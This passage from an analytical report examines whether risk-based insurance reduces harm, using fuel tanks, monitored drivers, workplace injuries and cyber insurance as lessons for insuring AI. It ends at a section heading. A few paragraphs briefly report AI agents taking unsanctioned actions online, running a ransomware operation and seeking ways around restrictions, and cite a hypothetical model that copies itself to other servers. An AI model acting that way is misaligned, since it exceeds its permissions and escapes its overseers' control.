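The clearest evidence for risk-based premiums comes from underground fuel tanks, most of which belong to gas stations. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) examines what happened when Michigan replaced a flat-fee public scheme with private insurance.

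In the late 1980s, new federal rules required tank owners to show they could pay for leaks, with at least $1 million of cover per leak from an insurer or a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds, which charged every owner the same fee, typically about $100 per tank a year, and got most of their money from fuel taxes. By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 its tank owners had to buy private insurance.

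Private insurers based their premiums on the tank's construction and age. In 2004 one large insurer charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A past leak raised the premium by 10–20%. An owner with three 25-year-old single-walled tanks could save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them a year sooner. Yin and colleagues estimate that bringing a $100,000 project forward by a year cost about $2,700, so the savings were just enough to justify early replacement.

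The researchers had records of about 236,000 tanks from 1990 to 2003. They compared the number of sites that reported leaks before and after the change:

| State | Cover after mid-1995 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private, priced by risk | 6.51 | 2.56 | −61% |
| Illinois | State fund, flat fee | 5.23 | 2.82 | −46% |
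| Indiana | State fund, flat fee | 3.62 | 1.84 | −49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, because many old stations closed and federal rules required better tanks by the end of 1998. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's. Yin and colleagues attribute this difference to private insurance. The difference equals 23% of Michigan's original rate, or about 3,200 fewer leaks over eight years. At an average cleanup cost of $125,000 per leak, the saving is about $400 million.

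That calculation assumes that Michigan's rate would otherwise have fallen by as many leaks per 100 sites as Illinois's did. Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so it may have had more to gain from the federal rules. If its rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have dropped to 3.51 leaks per 100 sites a year. Private insurance would then have prevented 0.95 leaks per 100 sites a year, or about 2,000 in total, which is still a large effect. The timing also fits, since Michigan's leak rate was higher than Illinois's every year until 1995 and lower in most years afterwards.

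About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open. On average, these stations cut their number of tanks by 16%, while similar stations in Illinois kept about as many as before. The number of tanks over 20 years old at stations that stayed open was level in Michigan but rose by 31% in Illinois. The other half of the improvement came from stations that closed. The two states lost about the same share of their stations, but the ones that closed in Michigan had been more likely to leak, so closing them reduced pollution without making the remaining owners more careful.

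The study measures the effect of the whole switch to private insurance, and the discount for better tanks was only one part of that switch. Private cover cost more on average than the state fee, which could have driven some weak stations out of business even if every owner had paid the same premium. Some insurers also refused to cover old tanks, and some steered owners towards particular maintenance firms. Government inspections are less likely to explain the effect, because Michigan and Illinois each inspected 30–40% of sites a year.

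Private insurance also gave owners a new reason to hide leaks, since reporting one raised their premium. Yin and colleagues doubt that many owners hid leaks. The fine for failing to report a leak was $11,000 a day, and an owner could expect someone to discover the leak when the station closed or changed owners.

A more serious weakness is that only one of the three states changed its system, so anything else that reduced leaks in Michigan after 1995 would look like an effect of insurance. Yin and colleagues called for others to repeat the study in the nine states that had since closed their own funds.

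The study also compares two kinds of insurance, so it does not show directly that risk-based insurance is better than none. But gas stations are the kind of business where Trout's framework predicts an improvement. Many are small, and cleaning up a bad leak can cost more than all the profit a station will ever make. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, argue that fines do not work well on such firms, which can escape them through bankruptcy, and that safety rules fail because firms ignore them. Compulsory insurance makes the firm pay something before an accident, while it still has money.

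### Drivers who knew their insurer was watching

An insurer can learn a tank's age from a form, but it needs a device in the car to see how fast a customer drives. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studies a large American insurer that offered new customers such a device. It recorded mileage, night driving, high speeds and hard braking for up to six months. Drivers got a small discount for signing up (4.6% on average in the data used for the main model) and later a discount or surcharge based on their driving score.

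Jin and Vasserman compared the same drivers during and after monitoring. They then subtracted the change over the same period among drivers who had never been monitored, a method called difference-in-differences. Comparing monitored drivers directly with everyone else would be misleading, because careful drivers have more reason to volunteer. The study's main sample contained about 756,000 drivers.

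Monitoring reduced claims by 9 per 1,000 drivers, or 23%, over a six-month period. Drivers used the device for only 142 days on average, so Jin and Vasserman estimate that a full six months of monitoring would have cut claims by about 30%.

During that first period, monitored drivers had 14 fewer claims per 1,000 than unmonitored drivers with similar characteristics. So 9 of the 14 came from driving more safely, and the other 5 from safer drivers choosing to take part. An insurer that attributed the whole difference to the device would overstate its effect by more than half. AI insurers face the same problem if they compare customers who volunteer for audits with those who do not.

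Most of the improvement disappeared when monitoring stopped. Drivers kept their discount but could no longer increase it by driving well. Their scores still helped the insurer predict later claims, as drivers who scored one standard deviation worse than average had 29% more claims in the next six months.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the discount. The device beeped when someone drove badly, and people often behave better when they know someone is watching. Jin and Vasserman say they cannot separate these effects from the response to the discount. Some drivers may also have driven less, since the score penalised high mileage. This would reduce accidents and look like an improvement in the study, which counted claims per driver instead of per mile, even if people drove no more carefully.

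The study covers only volunteers, and only 10–20% of new customers completed the programme. Those who refused may have been less able to improve. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average driver would need $93 in compensation for being monitored. The insurer's data begin when a driver joins, so the researchers could not check how monitored drivers had behaved before then, but they did check that claims in the two groups followed similar trends after monitoring ended.

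### Car insurance and road deaths

Before such devices existed, car insurers had to rely on facts like age and accident history. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws in Traffic Fatalities*, tested how this kind of insurance affects road safety. They used data on all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, when many states made car insurance compulsory. They found that insuring more drivers led to more deaths.

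States with many insured drivers may differ from other states in ways that affect road deaths, such as income or traffic, so Cohen and Dehejia used instrumental variables rather than a simple comparison of states. This method relies on something that changes how many drivers have insurance but has no other effect on road deaths. A law that makes insurance compulsory could work, unless states that pass one tend to change their policing or speed limits at the same time. State data from 1982 to 2006 show a similar pattern, with higher death rates where states had raised the minimum cover that drivers must buy.

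Cohen and Dehejia also found that no-fault laws increased deaths by about 6%. NBER's *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities*, a summary of the same study, puts the increase at about 10%. The summary suggests that drivers who expect to pay less after an accident may speed, drink, skip the seat belt, keep an older car or drive more.

Trout, who thinks no-fault liability works well with insurance, uses "no-fault" in a different sense from Cohen and Dehejia. In car insurance, a no-fault law limits the right to sue, so a careless driver is liable for less. Trout means a rule under which a company must pay for the harm it causes even if nobody can prove negligence, which makes the company liable for more. Cohen and Dehejia's finding is therefore a reason to avoid laws that limit the right to sue over AI harm, but it provides little evidence about the rule Trout describes.

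The main finding, that making drivers buy insurance did not make them safer, is harder for advocates of compulsory AI insurance to dismiss. Bad drivers usually pay more, but accidents are so rare that a driver can be careless for years before the premium goes up. An AI deployer whose premium depends on its revenue and claims history would be in much the same position.

### Workplace deaths

Workers' compensation has a better record. Employers must pay for injuries at work regardless of fault, and most buy insurance to cover this. Viscusi and Moore (1989), in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, combined a 1982 survey of American workers with government data on deaths at work to examine how death rates varied with the benefits that injured workers could receive. More generous benefits make insurance more expensive for employers, which gives them a reason to prevent injuries, but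 may also make workers less careful. Viscusi and Moore concluded that the effect on employers was larger, and that death rates would be more than 20% higher without workers' compensation.

That figure is an extrapolation, because every state had workers' compensation in 1982 and nobody could observe workplaces without it. The data also come from a single year, and states with generous benefits may have had safer workplaces for other reasons.

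The estimate also combines the effects of insurance and liability. Abolishing workers' compensation would remove the employer's duty to pay as well as the insurance that covers it. An employer that had to pay for every injury itself might be at least as careful as one with insurance. A large employer's premium depends closely on its own claims, while a small employer mostly pays the average rate for its industry. If premiums cause the improvement, large employers should therefore respond more strongly to higher benefits than small ones.

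Trout describes how insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into workplaces after states made employers responsible for injuries in the 1910s. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Insurers probably contributed, but machinery and working practices also changed a great deal over those years, and there is no group of uninsured workplaces to compare with the insured ones.

The findings on cars and workplaces are compatible. Car insurance covered costs that careless drivers might otherwise have paid, whereas workers' compensation made employers responsible for costs they had often avoided, then spread those costs through premiums. Requiring AI companies to buy insurance could resemble either case, depending on whether the requirement also makes them liable for more harm.

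### Which of these conditions AI companies meet

In the cases where insurance seems to have reduced harm, the insurer could observe at least some precautions, losses were frequent enough to affect prices, and it was fairly clear who had to pay. AI deployers meet some of these conditions, and developers of the most capable models meet fewer:

| Insured | Can the insurer see the precautions? | How often do losses occur? | Is it clear who pays? |
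|---|---|---|---|
| Tank owner | Yes, from the tank's age and construction | Several leaks per 100 sites a year | Yes, the owner |
| Monitored driver | Yes, while the device is in the car | Several claims per 100 drivers a year | Usually the driver at fault |
| Employer | Partly, through inspections | Injuries often, deaths rarely | Yes, the employer |
| AI deployer | Partly, through tests and logs | Errors often, claims apparently seldom | Often, when the victim is its own customer |
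| AI developer | Only with access to its internal work | Lawsuits fairly often, catastrophes very rarely | Often disputed |

The lender's human check is fairly easy to observe, because the system can log who approved each answer. But a busy manager can switch the check off in a minute, so the monitored drivers are a closer comparison than the double-walled tanks, which last for decades. An annual discount would reward a deployer that uses the safeguard only for a few weeks around an audit. The insurer would need access to the logs throughout the year, and some deployers would refuse, as most drivers did.

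A developer's most important precautions may come before anyone outside the company has used the model. One of Trout's examples is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits serious cybercrimes. To reward a developer for preventing this, an insurer would have to inspect the developer's internal security and tests, because there would be almost no past claims to go on. Risk-based premiums are more promising for copyright, since developers have already faced large claims and an insurer could ask what data they trained on.

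Most of the distortions on Trout's list affect AI developers. They are racing each other, they can copy each other's safety research, and even a rich developer could not pay for the damage from a large enough disaster. Insurance could therefore make them much more careful, but insurers are less able to do this than they were with fuel tanks.

The gas station example also suggests that insurance can be useful for smaller losses than the catastrophes Trout emphasises. A typical leak cost about $125,000, harmed people who were not the station's customers, and could ruin a small owner. A small AI vendor whose agent damages other companies' data is in a similar position. Its insurer might be able to check the agent's permissions and backups almost as easily as a gas station's insurer can check the age of a tank.

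An insurer could test whether a discount works by introducing it in some states a year before others and comparing claims. It would need enough customers to detect a difference and would have to keep inspections and other conditions the same in both groups. Outsiders cannot make this comparison while AI insurers keep their claims histories private.

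## Did cyber insurance improve security, and would AI insurance follow the same course?

Cyber insurance is the most cited precedent in the debate over AI insurance. It has grown into a large and mostly profitable business, but whether it made its customers harder to hack is much less certain. Sceptics and supporters of AI insurance draw opposite lessons from it.

### What the US government hoped for in 2012

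On 22 October 2012, officials, insurers, risk managers, security experts and academics met in Arlington, Virginia, to discuss what was holding back the cyber insurance market. According to the Department of Homeland Security's *Cybersecurity Insurance Workshop* (2012), the computer scientist Tyler Moore told them that in a bigger market, insurers might charge less to firms that adopted specific safeguards. To set those discounts correctly, insurers would have to find out which safeguards worked. Firms could then weigh the cost of a safeguard against the saving on their premium, as the lender did in the first section. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* had already listed discounts for better protection among the incentives that insurance would create.

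The participants also described the obstacles. Insurers had little loss data and no agreed standards for comparing companies' security. Many companies wrongly believed that their ordinary policies already covered cyber losses. Cover for stolen personal data had sold best, because there was plenty of public information about such thefts. Moore said limits were usually between $1 million and $50 million. Today's specialist AI policies have about the same maximum.

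### Why the discounts did not follow

*The Role of Cyber Insurance in Securing the Private Sector* (2019), a memo from the Washington think tank FDD, found that insurers had not used premiums to encourage better security. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) give several reasons for this in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*.

One problem was that most cyber incidents stayed secret. State laws made companies report thefts of personal data, but not most ransomware attacks (in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment) or espionage. Insurers got some of the missing data from their own claims, but attackers changed their methods as defences improved, so past claims were a poor guide to future ones. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers and led to steep price rises.

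Insurers also rarely checked what customers told them. They relied on long questionnaires, which can show that a company uses a security control but not that it uses it properly. Multi-factor authentication, for example, requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, as well as a password. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that a company may have it but forget to switch it on for some old accounts.

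Suppose 90 companies truthfully answer that they use multi-factor authentication, but half of them have left such a gap. The expected loss is $20,000 a year for a company without a gap and $60,000 for a company with one. The insurer sees 90 identical answers, so it bases every premium on the average of $40,000. A company that closes its gap cuts its expected loss by $40,000 a year, but its premium stays the same because it had already answered yes.

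A technical inspection would find the gap, but insurers that inspect thoroughly can lose business to those that don't. Schwarcz and Wolff say brokers and clients press for light assessments. The premium may also be too small to pay for an inspection. If a small company pays $20,000 and 35% of that is loading, the insurer has $7,000 for all its expenses, capital and profit, and can't spend $10,000 on an inspection. Most insurers therefore set premiums by revenue and industry. In 2012, though, participants at the Department of Homeland Security workshop said some insurers studied how seriously a company took security and wrote a policy to suit it.

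Lawyers made it harder for insurers to learn from the claims they paid. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2015 study by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, in which the average breached company spent $1.07 million on legal costs and $990,000 on detection and forensic investigation. With so much at stake in court, the lawyers whom insurers supplied to oversee investigations sometimes did not want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, because plaintiffs might obtain the record. Trout accepts this and adds that some of these lawyers stopped forensic firms from sharing their findings even with the hacked company, which might then not know what to fix.

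### Trout's reply

Trout argues that cyber insurers have since started to solve the information problem. They now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses instead of relying only on an annual questionnaire. Scans over the internet cannot detect everything inside a company, but insurers have also formed partnerships with the large cloud providers, which already hold much of the information they need. He says insurers have also come to agree on requiring certain controls, including multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection, which is software that monitors laptops and servers for signs of an intruder.

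In the example, the insurer could scan the 90 companies and refuse to renew the policies of the 45 with a gap until they close it, which would reduce their combined expected loss by $1.8 million a year. This only works if the companies need the policy and the scan finds the gap. The requirement gives the other 45 no reason to improve further.

Trout's other argument, that even crude premiums discourage excessive activity, is weaker for cyber insurance than for AI. If a company with $100 million in revenue pays a $100,000 premium that rises in proportion to revenue, each extra dollar of sales adds a tenth of a cent to the premium. No company would turn away customers to save that, and having fewer sales would not necessarily make the company easier to defend. If an AI insurer charged by the number of tasks an agent performs, the premium would track the risk much more closely.

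He also points to the loss ratio, which is claims divided by premiums. In his 2025 article, he gives 40–60% as the usual target and says cyber insurers have generally kept to it, apart from the surge in 2020 and 2021. The ratio was 32.4% in 2017, even though the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks that year caused about $3.1 billion in insured losses worldwide. Trout takes this as a sign that insurers had priced in major attacks. But a ratio below his target range suggests they charged too much. If much of the NotPetya loss fell on other kinds of policy, such as property insurance, the cyber ratio would also be weak evidence of how well cyber insurers had prepared for it.

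An insurer can have a good loss ratio without rewarding care. If it charges all 90 companies $80,000, its loss ratio is 50%, which is on target. But the ratio is 25% for the half without a gap and 75% for the half with one, so the more careful companies subsidize the others. Trout concedes that industry totals are little evidence of how accurately insurers price individual customers, and that exclusions and low limits for catastrophes helped to keep the business profitable.

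CSIS takes both sides in the same paper. It first describes cyber insurers as the only regulator that kept pace with the technology, and says their requirements determined how companies protected themselves in practice. Later it accepts the sceptics' view that cyber insurers priced risk without making customers control it, and never acquired tools to see inside customers' defences. This later view is hard to reconcile with the scanning that Trout describes, unless CSIS considers such scans too shallow to count.

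### Did attacks become rarer?

Trout shows that insurers changed what they ask for, but most of the evidence in this debate does not show whether their customers then suffered fewer or smaller losses. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, writes that nervous insurers made multi-factor authentication an industry standard in the 2010s, but gives no figures. Software companies and regulators were also promoting it, and companies frightened by news of ransomware might have adopted it without being asked.

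Insurance could help improve security. *The Current State of Cyber Insurance and Regulation* (Erkan-Barlow and Wells-Dietel, 2023) reviews research showing that managers have an incentive to put off security spending to meet the stock market's earnings expectations. In Trout's framework, that leaves room for an insurer to improve on what the company would do alone.

In theory, cyber insurance may improve how firms respond to breaches rather than how well they prevent them. *Cyber Insurance and Post-Breach Services* models an insured firm and an uninsured one. In most cases, the insured firm does less to prevent a breach (moral hazard) but more to limit the damage afterward. Insurers' reporting requirements fit this result. According to FDD, most insurers pay only if the customer reports an incident soon after discovering it, usually within 30 or 60 days. Insurance could therefore reduce the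 losses from attacks without reducing their number, and a study that counted only attacks would miss this benefit.

Figures on individual controls are easy to misread. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2025 study by IBM, which sells security services, in which 13% of the companies surveyed had suffered a breach of an AI model or application. Of those, 97% had no access controls on their AI systems. That sounds like strong evidence for access controls, but it depends on how many of the other companies lacked them too:

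| Share of unbreached companies without access controls (assumed) | Breach rate without the controls | Breach rate with them |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 13% | 13% |
| 90% | 14% | 4% |
| 50% | 22% | 0.9% |

An insurer is better placed than a survey to fill in the missing number, because it has files on customers who never made a claim. But it can't compare them with customers who did if its lawyers kept the state of the safeguards out of the claim files. It also loses its comparison group once it requires a control from every customer. If customers with a control do make fewer claims, they may also be more careful in other ways, like the drivers who volunteered for monitoring. Insurers that also sell security services have an interest in reporting that those services work.

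An outside researcher could compare how attack rates change after companies buy insurance with how they change at similar companies that don't, but the study would need a large sample. Suppose 2% of uninsured companies suffer a serious attack each year and insurance cuts that by a quarter, close to the effect that Yin and colleagues attribute to private insurance for Michigan's fuel tanks. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in one year, the researcher would need about 10,800 insured companies and as many uninsured ones. If insured companies are quicker to notice and report attacks, as their policies require, the data could show more attacks among them even if they were safer.

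Even a perfect comparison of insured and uninsured companies would leave out effects on everyone else. Trout notes that when one company strengthens its defences, attackers may turn to another, so a fall in attacks on insured companies could partly be a shift to uninsured ones. CSIS summarises Schwarcz and Wolff's argument that by routinely reimbursing ransoms, insurers arguably financed the criminals they were insuring against. That money would pay for attacks on both groups, so comparing them would not show the effect.

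### How AI differs from cyber

The first difference is that almost every cyber incident involves a deliberate attack, whereas a chatbot that invents a refund policy has made a mistake. Mistakes should be easier to predict than attacks, because attackers adapt to outwit the insurer. Schwarcz and Wolff accept this in principle, but think AI changes too fast for past mistakes to be much help in predicting new ones outside narrow, well-established uses. Trout counts this difference in favour of AI insurance, provided AI systems are not scheming against their creators.

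That proviso has become more important. In July 2026, the security firm Sysdig documented a ransomware operation in which a person chose the target and an AI agent did everything else. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs. An agent that looks for a way around its restrictions is more like a burglar than a faulty appliance, even if nobody told it to break in. The difference still favours AI insurance for chatbots and other systems with few permissions, but it may not for capable agents.

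Insurers can also test an AI system before they cover it. Trout contrasts this with nuclear power, where nobody could cheaply stress-test a live reactor. Schwarcz and Wolff reply that AI systems are, if anything, harder to assess than ordinary computer networks, and that few insurers employ people who could assess them. Both points can be right, because a test can be cheap to run but hard to interpret. Security experts could test computer networks too, but cyber insurers mostly sent questionnaires instead. Testing will help AI insurers only if they are willing to pay for it and to turn away customers who refuse to be tested.

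Some models are not open to testing at all. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that is exceptionally good at finding software flaws, to vetted users. An analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, cited by CSIS, concluded that insurers cannot evaluate the most advanced models because releases are restricted and public benchmarks are now too easy. This is a serious obstacle to insuring the developers of these models, though it hardly affects an insurer that wants to test a shop's chatbot.

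Knowledge about AI also goes out of date faster, which counts against AI insurance. CSIS says that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, from narrow policies in the late 1990s to a mainstream product in the late 2010s. Much of the loss data came from a few large breaches between 2013 and 2017, at companies such as Target and Equifax. An AI insurer that waited as long for data would be basing its prices on systems that nobody had used for years. AI is also making cyber risk change faster. Gallagher Re estimates that the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use by attackers has fallen from more than two years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026, so annual questionnaires and even weekly scans are usually too slow to help.

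Some precautions last, though. Multi-factor authentication has stayed useful through many changes in attackers' methods because it doesn't depend on predicting the next attack. For AI agents, the closest equivalents are probably limits on what an agent may do, human approval for large payments, and backups of anything the agent can delete. These reduce the damage whichever model the company uses. Trout suggests that insurers could also require defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the AI reads. Such defences are much newer than multi-factor authentication, so insurers would have less reason to expect them to last.

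Shared suppliers are also a problem for AI insurance, though perhaps no more than they were for cyber insurance. With ordinary software, too, one supplier's failure can hurt many companies. Moore warned the 2012 workshop about the risk from dominant platforms, and CSIS cites the 2024 CrowdStrike outage as an example. CSIS therefore draws too sharp a contrast when it argues that a fault in a popular AI model could hurt thousands of companies at once, while a breach at one company does not automatically spread to others that use the same software. Shared suppliers can also help safety, because if an insurer finds a fault in a model that many of its customers use, the developer can fix it for all of them.

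Most cyber cover is now sold as a separate policy, while AI losses can fall under professional liability, employment, cyber or general liability insurance. Schwarcz and Wolff think this will make it harder for insurers to build up expertise in AI. Insurers' existing expertise partly offsets this, because an underwriter who knows what discrimination lawsuits cost can use that knowledge when software rejects job applicants. AI cover may also become more separate over time. Cyber losses once fell under general policies too, until insurers excluded them and sold separate cover, and lawyers who advise insurers see the new AI exclusions as the first step in the same process.

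Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect AI insurance to grow much as cyber insurance did, from a very small market to one they put at $16.5 billion in the United States. Abraham is also among the scholars who doubt that insurers make good regulators, which is consistent because a market can grow without making anyone safer. Shostack + Friends Blog's *AI Insurance Won't Save You* predicts instead that no customer will ever be paid. The history of cyber insurance is weak support for that prediction, since the same post says that mispriced premiums often drained cyber insurers' reserves, which happens when insurers pay claims.

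### Agreement on incident data

Better incident data is the one thing both sides want the government to help produce. Schwarcz and Wolff go furthest. They would make companies report AI harms and carry out audits and tests now, without waiting to see whether insurers can get them to do so.

Cyber insurance shows how long insurers can wait for incident data. In 2012, the workshop's participants asked for a secure way to share anonymous incident reports. *Cyber-incident sharing needed to grasp risk, says industry* (Hemenway, 2014) reported that insurers were still asking two years later. *Homeland Security's NPPD paper* (Finan, 2015) described the department's work, led by Finan, on the value of a shared data repository. Congress did not pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents until 2022, and in October 2025 Schwarcz and Wolff did not expect reporting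 to begin until 2026. They blame the delay on officials who assumed that insurers would collect the data themselves. But insurers had said from the start that they needed the government's help.

Compulsory reporting would not be enough to produce discounts for safeguards. Companies had to disclose only one kind of cyber incident, the theft of personal data. Insurers learned to sell cover for it but still based most premiums on revenue and industry. A company can disclose a theft without explaining which safeguard failed. To work out how much a safeguard reduces risk, insurers would need reports that list the safeguards in place at the time, and the same information about companies that had no incident.

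California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025, covers part of this by requiring large AI companies to report their safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff like that it relies on reporting instead of liability. Trout calls it a step in the right direction but would add no-fault liability for certain catastrophes.

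## How quickly does a premium respond when the risk changes?

With better incident reports, insurers would learn of a new danger sooner, but premiums would still take time to follow. A change in risk first has to cause incidents, and the people harmed have to make claims. The insurer then has to settle those claims or estimate their cost, analyse the results, get a new rate approved where the law requires it, and wait for each policy to come up for renewal. An AI developer may replace the model before this process ends.

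### From an incident to a new price

A yearly policy normally fixes the price until renewal. If renewal dates are spread evenly over the year, a new price reaches some policyholders the next day and others almost a year later, with an average wait of six months. After three months, only a quarter of policyholders are paying the new price.

AI developers release new models faster than that. Anthropic published its safety report on the model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and released Fable 5.1 about twelve weeks later, on 1 September. Claude Opus 5.5, another major Anthropic model, followed three weeks later. If successors arrived every twelve weeks, two would appear during the average wait for renewal alone.

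The earlier stages add to the delay. Suppose customers take three months to file a claim, the insurer needs six months of claims to see a pattern, and analysis and approval take another three months. The new price is ready after a year and reaches the average customer after 18 months, by which time six successors could have come out.

Settlement can take longer still. S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* notes that cyber claims can develop slowly after a customer reports an incident. An insurer can estimate the cost of open claims instead of waiting for them to settle, but the estimate may be badly wrong for a new kind of claim.

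American insurers file their rates with state regulators, and some states must approve a rate before an insurer can use it. The excess and surplus market, which takes risks that ordinary insurers decline, is largely free of these rules. *AI should inform underwriting decisions, not make them* (Sellers, 2026) reports that CFC's new US head thinks AI and the limits of state regulation are pushing more risk into that market. CFC, a specialist insurer, could gain from the shift. Insurers in that market don't have to wait for a regulator to approve a rate, but they still have to wait for claims or renewal.

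The delay also weakens the reward for taking precautions. If the lender in the first section adds its human check halfway through the policy year, it spends $15,000 on the check before its premium falls. It could avoid that cost by waiting until renewal, but its customers would then face greater risk for another six months.

Long contracts slow the response further. *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that buyers could generally get long-term agreements in the third quarter of 2026. If an agreement fixes the price for three years, the average wait for a new price rises from six months to 18.

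### How many claims it takes to notice a change

Even if every claim were reported immediately, an insurer could not immediately tell a change in risk from bad luck. An insurer with 500 AI policies, each with a 1% chance of a claim in a year, expects five claims that year. If a new model doubles that chance, the expected number rises to ten.

At the old rate, the insurer would still see ten or more claims in about 3% of years, and nine or more in about 7%. If it wants no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has to wait for ten claims. If the rate has doubled, it will see fewer than ten claims about 46% of the time, and so miss the change after a full year of data.

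| Time since the rate doubled | Claims expected at the old rate | Claims expected at the new rate | Claims needed to conclude that the rate rose | Chance of missing the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.25 | 2.5 | 4 | 76% |
| 6 months | 2.5 | 5 | 6 | 62% |
| 1 year | 5 | 10 | 10 | 46% |
| 2 years | 10 | 20 | 16 | 16% |

Having more customers makes the doubling much easier to detect. With 5,000 policies, the insurer would miss it only about 13% of the time after three months. Several small insurers could get the same benefit by pooling their claims.

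The insurer can also act on weaker evidence. If it raises prices after eight claims in a year instead of ten, it misses the doubling only 22% of the time, but the chance of raising prices when nothing has changed goes up to 13%. It could instead raise the rate slightly with each extra claim, as a credibility formula does, but customers would then pay slightly more even when the extra claims were due to chance.

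An improvement is even harder to detect. If all 500 customers adopt a safeguard that halves the claim rate, the insurer expects 2.5 claims instead of five. By the same 5% standard, it must receive one claim or none before it can conclude that the rate fell, so it would miss the improvement 71% of the time. An insurer that relied on claims alone would therefore be slower to reward a safeguard than to penalise a new danger.

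These figures assume that claims are independent. If one faulty model caused ten customers to claim in the same week, the insurer would notice the fault without any statistical test, but it would already owe the money.

### The ransomware surge

Ransomware is the best-documented case of cyber premiums following a change in risk. S&P Global reports that the number of attacks rose by 232% between 2019 and 2021. This raised insurers' loss ratio on cyber policies from 44.8% in 2019 to 67.8% in 2020, according to figures from the rating agency AM Best cited in the Casualty Actuarial Society's *CS4 Cyber Insurance* (2022).

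Cyber insurance prices began to climb steeply in 2020, but the largest increases came late in 2021. Bloomberg Law's *U.S. Cyber Insurance Costs Surge as Ransomware Drives Claims* (2021) reports that cyber prices for American clients of the insurance broker Marsh rose 96% in the year to the third quarter of 2021, the largest yearly increase Marsh had recorded since 2015. The yearly increase reached 130% in the fourth quarter, according to Insurance Journal's *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Keep Moderating, With Exception of Cyber* (2022). At that rate, a policy that cost $100,000 at the end of 2020 would have cost about $230,000 a year later.

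The steepest increases therefore came about a year after the jump in the loss ratio, and up to two years after attacks started to multiply. By then the losses were already easing. Another rating agency, Fitch, put the loss ratio at 73% in 2020 and 62% in 2021, although higher premiums would have lowered it even if claims had stayed the same. In June 2022, a Marsh broker told Dyson (2022) that claims had plateaued.

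Insurers tightened their conditions over roughly the same period. Insurance Times' *The rate increase has been driven by a rise in ransomware claims* reports that retentions rose for 59% of clients in the fourth quarter of 2021, and that customers in all industries bought less cover that year. Insurance Business' *Cyber insurance sees pricing surge* describes insurers' attention to multi-factor authentication, incident response plans and supplier security. In early 2022 Marsh called higher prices, lower capacity and stricter underwriting consistent trends of the past couple of years. That suggests conditions and prices changed at roughly the same time.

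Prices also seem to have risen by more than the losses of 2020 required. If losses had stayed the same, a 51% rise in premiums would have brought the loss ratio from 67.8% back to 44.8%. Insurers may have expected ransomware to keep growing, and Dyson reports that some loss ratios had gone above 100%. But some of the increase probably had more to do with how many insurers were still willing to cover the risk than with the risk itself.

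### Why premiums can move when the risk does not

Insurance prices go through an underwriting cycle. After heavy losses, insurers have less capital and some stop selling, so those that remain can charge well above the expected loss. High profits attract new capital and competitors, and prices fall again until the next heavy losses. People in the industry call a market with rising prices "hard" and one with falling prices "soft".

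In a soft market, a premium can fall while the risk rises. In the first section's example, an expected loss of $100,000 and a loading of 35% produced a premium of about $153,800. If the expected loss rises by 10% and competition cuts the loading to 25%, the lender's premium falls by about 5%, to about $146,700.

The global fall in cyber insurance prices began in the third quarter of 2023, according to Dyson (2026), and had lasted 13 quarters by September 2026. Prices were 6% lower than a year earlier in the third quarter of 2025 (Srivastava, *Global commercial insurance rates fall for fifth straight quarter, Marsh report says*) and 7% lower in the fourth (Cash.Online, *Prämienrückgang in der Industrieversicherung setzt sich fort*). Further falls of 5%, 5% and 4% followed in the first three quarters of 2026.

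Marsh attributes the general fall in commercial insurance prices to high insurer profits, surplus capital, cheaper reinsurance and better investment returns, according to *Ceny ubezpieczeń na świecie spadły o 6% w drugim kwartale 2026 roku*, a Polish account of its index. These causes have little to do with risk. In 2025, a cyberattack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for more than a month. Cyber insurance prices kept falling, partly because some of that year's large attacks hit companies with little or no cover. A Marsh broker told Dyson that competition in the UK was "a bit of a bloodbath", with prices down 19% for companies with revenues of £1–5 billion. Meanwhile, an underwriter at the insurer QBE was seeing more claims.

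Some of the fall in premiums may reflect better security. S&P Global Ratings credits better defences, insurers' security requirements and faster responses to attacks with keeping losses down, even as attacks become more frequent. It thinks a gradual return to higher prices is more likely than a sudden correction like the one in 2021. An outsider who sees only that premiums fell by 5% can't tell how much of the fall is due to security and how much to competition.

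The difference between a careful customer's premium and a careless one's influences behaviour more than the average premium does. That difference can persist in a soft market, but it shrinks. With a loading of 25%, the safeguard saves the lender about $66,700 a year instead of $76,900.

### Faster ways to change a price

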